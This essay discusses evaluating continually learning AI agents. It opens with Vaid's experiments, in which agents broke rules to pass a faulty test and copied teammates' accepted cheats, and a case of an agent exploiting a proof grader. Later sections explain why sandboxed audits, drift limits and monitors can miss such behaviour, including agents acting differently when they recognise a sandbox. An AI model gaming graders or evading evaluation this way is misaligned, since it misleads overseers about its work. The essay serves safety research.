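*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or write code that singled out particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

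Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents based on the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

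Live agents wrote these files, so part of the gap could come from problems on which cheating is easy, which would produce both more cheats in the file and more cheating afterwards. In a later experiment, Vaid chose what each file contained. One accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from a sentence telling agents that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it.

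Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer that read the code approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. When the file showed an accepted cheat followed by a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent of agents copied it, compared with 96 per cent without that line. Vaid suggests that agents may treat the acceptance label as permission, and many cited it in their written reasoning. Vaid's other explanation is that the file gives agents working code that passes the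 test, which would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

Cheating could carry over to other tasks. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat in their first file were given a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty file. On that problem, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39 against 32 per cent).

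Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, 30 per cent of agents were cheating three rounds after the cheat first spread. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

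An auditor who tested gpt-5.6-luna agents one at a time would have reported a cheating rate of about 7 per cent. Further tests would have made this figure more precise but no closer to 94 per cent. The models' weights were frozen throughout, so comparing them before and after would have shown no change. The agents changed their behaviour because of a few lines in a file that nobody had written at the time of the audit.

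Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so they don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use. In at least one large project, it started without being planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent working on mathematical proofs found a flaw in the grader that let it turn unproven conjectures into trivially true statements. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

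*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that just accumulating memories of past tasks could weaken an agent's safety behaviour and lead to reward hacking. A specific incident in the agent's experience could be enough to trigger this.

### Simulating many histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators build sandboxes in which a system goes through many long histories in parallel. The evaluators can write the inputs in advance, use simulated users who react to the system, or let the system choose its next step. At regular intervals, they pause learning and test the system's abilities and tendencies. The pause keeps the system from learning from the tests, which it could do under constant retesting. The results show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often it develops them.

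The same data can train a monitor for use after release. The monitor uses the system's current state and upcoming inputs to forecast how the system will behave later, so operators can intervene before the predicted behavior occurs. It should also report how uncertain each forecast is and flag histories that look like an attack.

The tests have to remain valid as the right answers change. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between answers instead of the answers themselves. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, for example, but a self-driving car should still obey them the same way by day and by night. An evaluator can test this without knowing what the laws will be.

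Realistic histories are harder to produce. For Vaid's agents, a sandbox would need teammates, a shared file and a grader that sometimes accepts bad work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* relays the researcher Alex Mallen's argument that, for an agent that works for months, evaluators may be able to invent a memory of the right size but will find it much harder to simulate the long chains of cause and effect that real work produces. A system that recognises the sandbox may also behave differently there.

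### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 300 independent histories of 100 steps each from a sandbox, and the agent meets its specification throughout each one. If a fraction p of all such histories contained a failure, the chance of drawing 300 with no failures would be (1 − p)^300, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of histories contain a failure. As with a Seldonian test, the result holds for any learning rule.

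But the bound covers only histories of that length from that sandbox. Suppose the auditor also knows that no history is more than 10 times as likely in use as in the sandbox. The chance of a history with a failure is then at most 10 times as high in use, so the bound rises to 10 per cent. The auditor would need about 3,000 clean histories to bring it back to 1 per cent.

Small differences at each step can add up to a large factor. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, each possible next event may be up to 1.05 times as likely in use as in the sandbox. A whole history of 100 steps may then be 1.05^100 ≈ 131 times as likely, and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, which means that it rules nothing out:

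| Steps in each history | Largest factor | Bound after 300 clean histories | Clean histories needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 490 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 11% | 3,400 |
| 100 | 131 | none | 39,400 |
| 200 | 17,300 | none | 5.2 million |

A real system can be as bad as this calculation allows. For example, a simulated supervisor in the sandbox might correct the agent at random, on average once in 21 steps, while nobody corrects it after release. At each step, every other event then becomes 21/20 = 1.05 times as likely after release. If the agent starts to cheat only after 100 steps without a correction, it cheats in (20/21)^100, or about 0.8 per cent, of the sandbox histories. A sample of 300 histories has about a one in ten chance of containing none of these, even though the agent always ends up cheating after release.

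Many shifts do much less damage. Suppose users object to the agent's answers at 50 per cent of steps in the sandbox and 52.5 per cent in deployment, independently each time, and nothing else changes. A failure rate of 1 per cent can then rise to at most about 3.4 per cent. But the auditor can use this lower limit only if they know exactly how the users will differ.

If Vaid's agents work alone in the sandbox, they never see a teammate's cheat get accepted, so there is no finite factor. An agent that cheats every time it sees this happen could still produce any number of clean histories in the sandbox.

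### Chaos and multiple attractors

Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences, is one of two obstacles that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe to predicting a learning system from sampled histories. A tiny difference d between two states grows to roughly d × e^(λt) after t steps, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If states range from 0 to 1 and differences double at every step, someone who knows the state to within a millionth can forecast it for about 20 steps. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely adds only 10 more steps, even if the forecaster knows the learning rule perfectly.

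Language models can show this kind of sensitivity. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared pairs of nearly identical reasoning runs. While both runs produced the same tokens, the distance between their internal states shrank. Once the tokens differed, the states quickly moved apart, because each run then had a different text to continue.

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested committees of five agents that debated three policy options for 20 rounds. They removed all randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. When they made small changes to the scenario's wording or formatting that preserved its meaning, the committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. A single round of independent judgements was often less sensitive to these changes, which suggests that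 the debate amplified the differences. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos in the strict mathematical sense.

*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) warns against taking an exact replay of a decision as evidence that the system is stable, because a replay shows only that the same starting point leads to the same result. It doesn't show what would happen if the starting point differed by one word.

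Some guarantees hold even when chaos makes forecasts unreliable. The rule "double x and drop the whole-number part" is chaotic, since small differences double at each step, but x provably stays between 0 and 1. The bound from 300 clean histories also holds, because it doesn't depend on similar histories having similar endings. But an auditor can't conclude that a history is safe just because a slightly different one was.

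The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are sets of states that it tends to enter and stay in. Which attractor it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. An auditor whose histories all lead to one attractor learns nothing about the others. If 1 history in 200 leads to a harmful attractor, a sample of 300 has a 22 per cent chance of missing it. An attacker who knows a history that leads there can cause the harmful behaviour every time, and it may last long after the attack ends.

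*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a similar finding from 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation usually ended in a region of style and content typical of that model. The same regions appeared with a different random seed or without assigned sides. When different models debated, they pulled each other towards their own regions, some much more strongly than others. For example, Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Twenty turns are too few to show that a conversation would stay in such a region, and Ko and Geiping call the regions only "attractor-like". Still, an evaluator who tests a model only with copies of itself could miss how it behaves with other partners.

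Vaid's teams may have had two attractors of this kind, one honest and one not. Suppose four agents all see the previous round's file and act independently, each with a 4 per cent chance of cheating after an honest round and a 94 per cent chance after a round with an accepted cheat. An honest team then has a 15 per cent chance of producing its first cheat in any round. Once it has, the chance that all four agents are honest in the next round is about 1 in 77,000. In a one-round test, 85 per cent of teams would stay honest, but only about 4 per cent would complete 20 rounds without cheating.

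One pair of diverging histories is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one new ending is enough to reveal another attractor. Ruling out both is much harder because it requires a statement about every state the system could be in. As with the earlier invariants, that statement has to come from the learning rule itself.

### Rules that forget

Developers could choose learning rules for which this proof is possible. One option is a contractive rule, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend. For some number c below 1, every pair of states s and s′ and every input x must satisfy

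|U(θ, s, x) − U(θ, s′, x)| ≤ c |s − s′|

If two copies of the system receive the same inputs, at most a fraction c^t of the original gap between their states remains after t steps. The running average has c = 0.9, so about 0.5 per cent remains after 50 steps. Because the gap always shrinks, the system can't be chaotic or have two separate attractors under the same inputs.

Contraction also makes sampling more useful, because the state depends almost entirely on recent experience. If the inputs to the running average lie between 0 and 10, its value after any history is within about 0.05 of what the last 50 inputs alone would have produced. An auditor can therefore test histories of 50 steps and require m to stay below 7.95 instead of 8. If each event may be up to 1.05 times as likely in use as in testing, then after 300 clean histories the chance that m is above 8 at any one moment is at most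 11 per cent, however long the system runs. The chance that m exceeds 8 at some point still grows with time.

Contraction also makes an assistant forget. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy once, an assistant with c = 0.9 retains about 0.5 per cent of the effect 50 messages later. With c = 0.999, the effect takes about 5,300 steps to fade that far, but the test histories would have to be just as long, and small shifts in experience would again make the bound useless. A file of notes that never deletes anything isn't contractive, because two copies that differ by one note will always differ by that note.

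Some evidence suggests that forgetting helps language agents too. When Shimao and colleagues let their committees remember only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, divergence slowed in all four scenarios. In Vaid's experiments, replacing the agent between tasks and passing on only its notes removed most of the carry-over. Neither result proves that the system is contractive, and many users want an assistant because it remembers.

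Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, so that it stays within the period over which forecasts are reliable. A circuit-breaker could pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track where the system is heading. The system's goals also matter, because a curious system explores more, which makes it more sensitive to small differences but helps it leave bad attractors. A system that tries to avoid surprises is more stable but may get stuck in a bad attractor.

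### Readable memory and open-ended learning

Developers also have to decide where to store what the agent learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* favours updates that are bounded, so the agent can't drift arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested, and legible, so people can read what it has learned. A text file of memories is the obvious example. If the agent develops a worrying goal, a reader may find it in the file and delete it.

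Steven Byrnes, a researcher quoted in the same post, doubts that text is enough for the most ambitious kind of learning. Over thousands of years, people have invented new fields and built further fields on top of them. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this, but argues that if they could, they would need to keep updating their weights. In his view, no context window could substitute for those updates when the models had to absorb centuries of new knowledge unlike anything in the training data. According to the post, some of the hardest research may indeed require unbounded updates, but companies will probably keep such agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. Competition from open models could, however, push companies to release the agents themselves.

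For ordinary office work, the case for text seems strong, but *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Anyone could read Vaid's shared files, but few readers would have guessed that one accepted cheat could raise cheating from 9 to 86 per cent. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent could pass on everything it has learned, including a harmful goal, without anyone stealing its weights.

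Another advantage of text is that it can be filtered. Developers often remove dangerous material from a model's original training data, but an agent that keeps learning may find the same material after release. An attacker can also supply it piece by piece, so that no single message looks suspicious. If the agent stores its memories as text, a filter can check what it retained as well as what it was shown. The filter might remove a recipe for a weapon, but a teammate's cheat would be harder to recognise because it looks much like ordinary code.

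Drift limits, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes as triggers for a new evaluation, depend just as much on what developers measure. A limit on how much the weights change would never have triggered in Vaid's experiments. A limit on how much new text the agents store would have been little better, since one line was enough to change their behaviour. Developers could instead measure behaviour by regularly giving a copy of the agent the same set of tests. These tests would need to include situations such as a shared file with an accepted cheat. Barez also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal are still intact. This might reveal damage before it affects behaviour, but the tools to do it don't yet exist.

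Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that companies should assess both a model's motivations at the start of deployment and whether they will stay stable throughout it. A harmful goal might arise in only a few unusual situations that tests before release are likely to miss, then spread to other copies of the model through shared files. Of the company reports the post reviews, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discusses this risk for a particular deployment.

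Preventing all learning after release would avoid many of these problems, but it would give up some benefits. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* lists better personalisation, knowledge that builds up over time, adaptation to a changing world and less need to retrain models from scratch. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that it could also help with safety, because developers could correct a harmful habit soon after it appears, and an agent with a detailed memory of its actions could explain them better if it was honest. However, it is unclear whether a method that teaches an agent new skills would be equally good at teaching it to behave well.

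AI safety researchers disagree about how soon these questions will become pressing. In a small survey, five of seven thought it less than 50 per cent likely that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most jobs would learn continually. Eight of nine expected agents built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to change the goals of the first such systems significantly.
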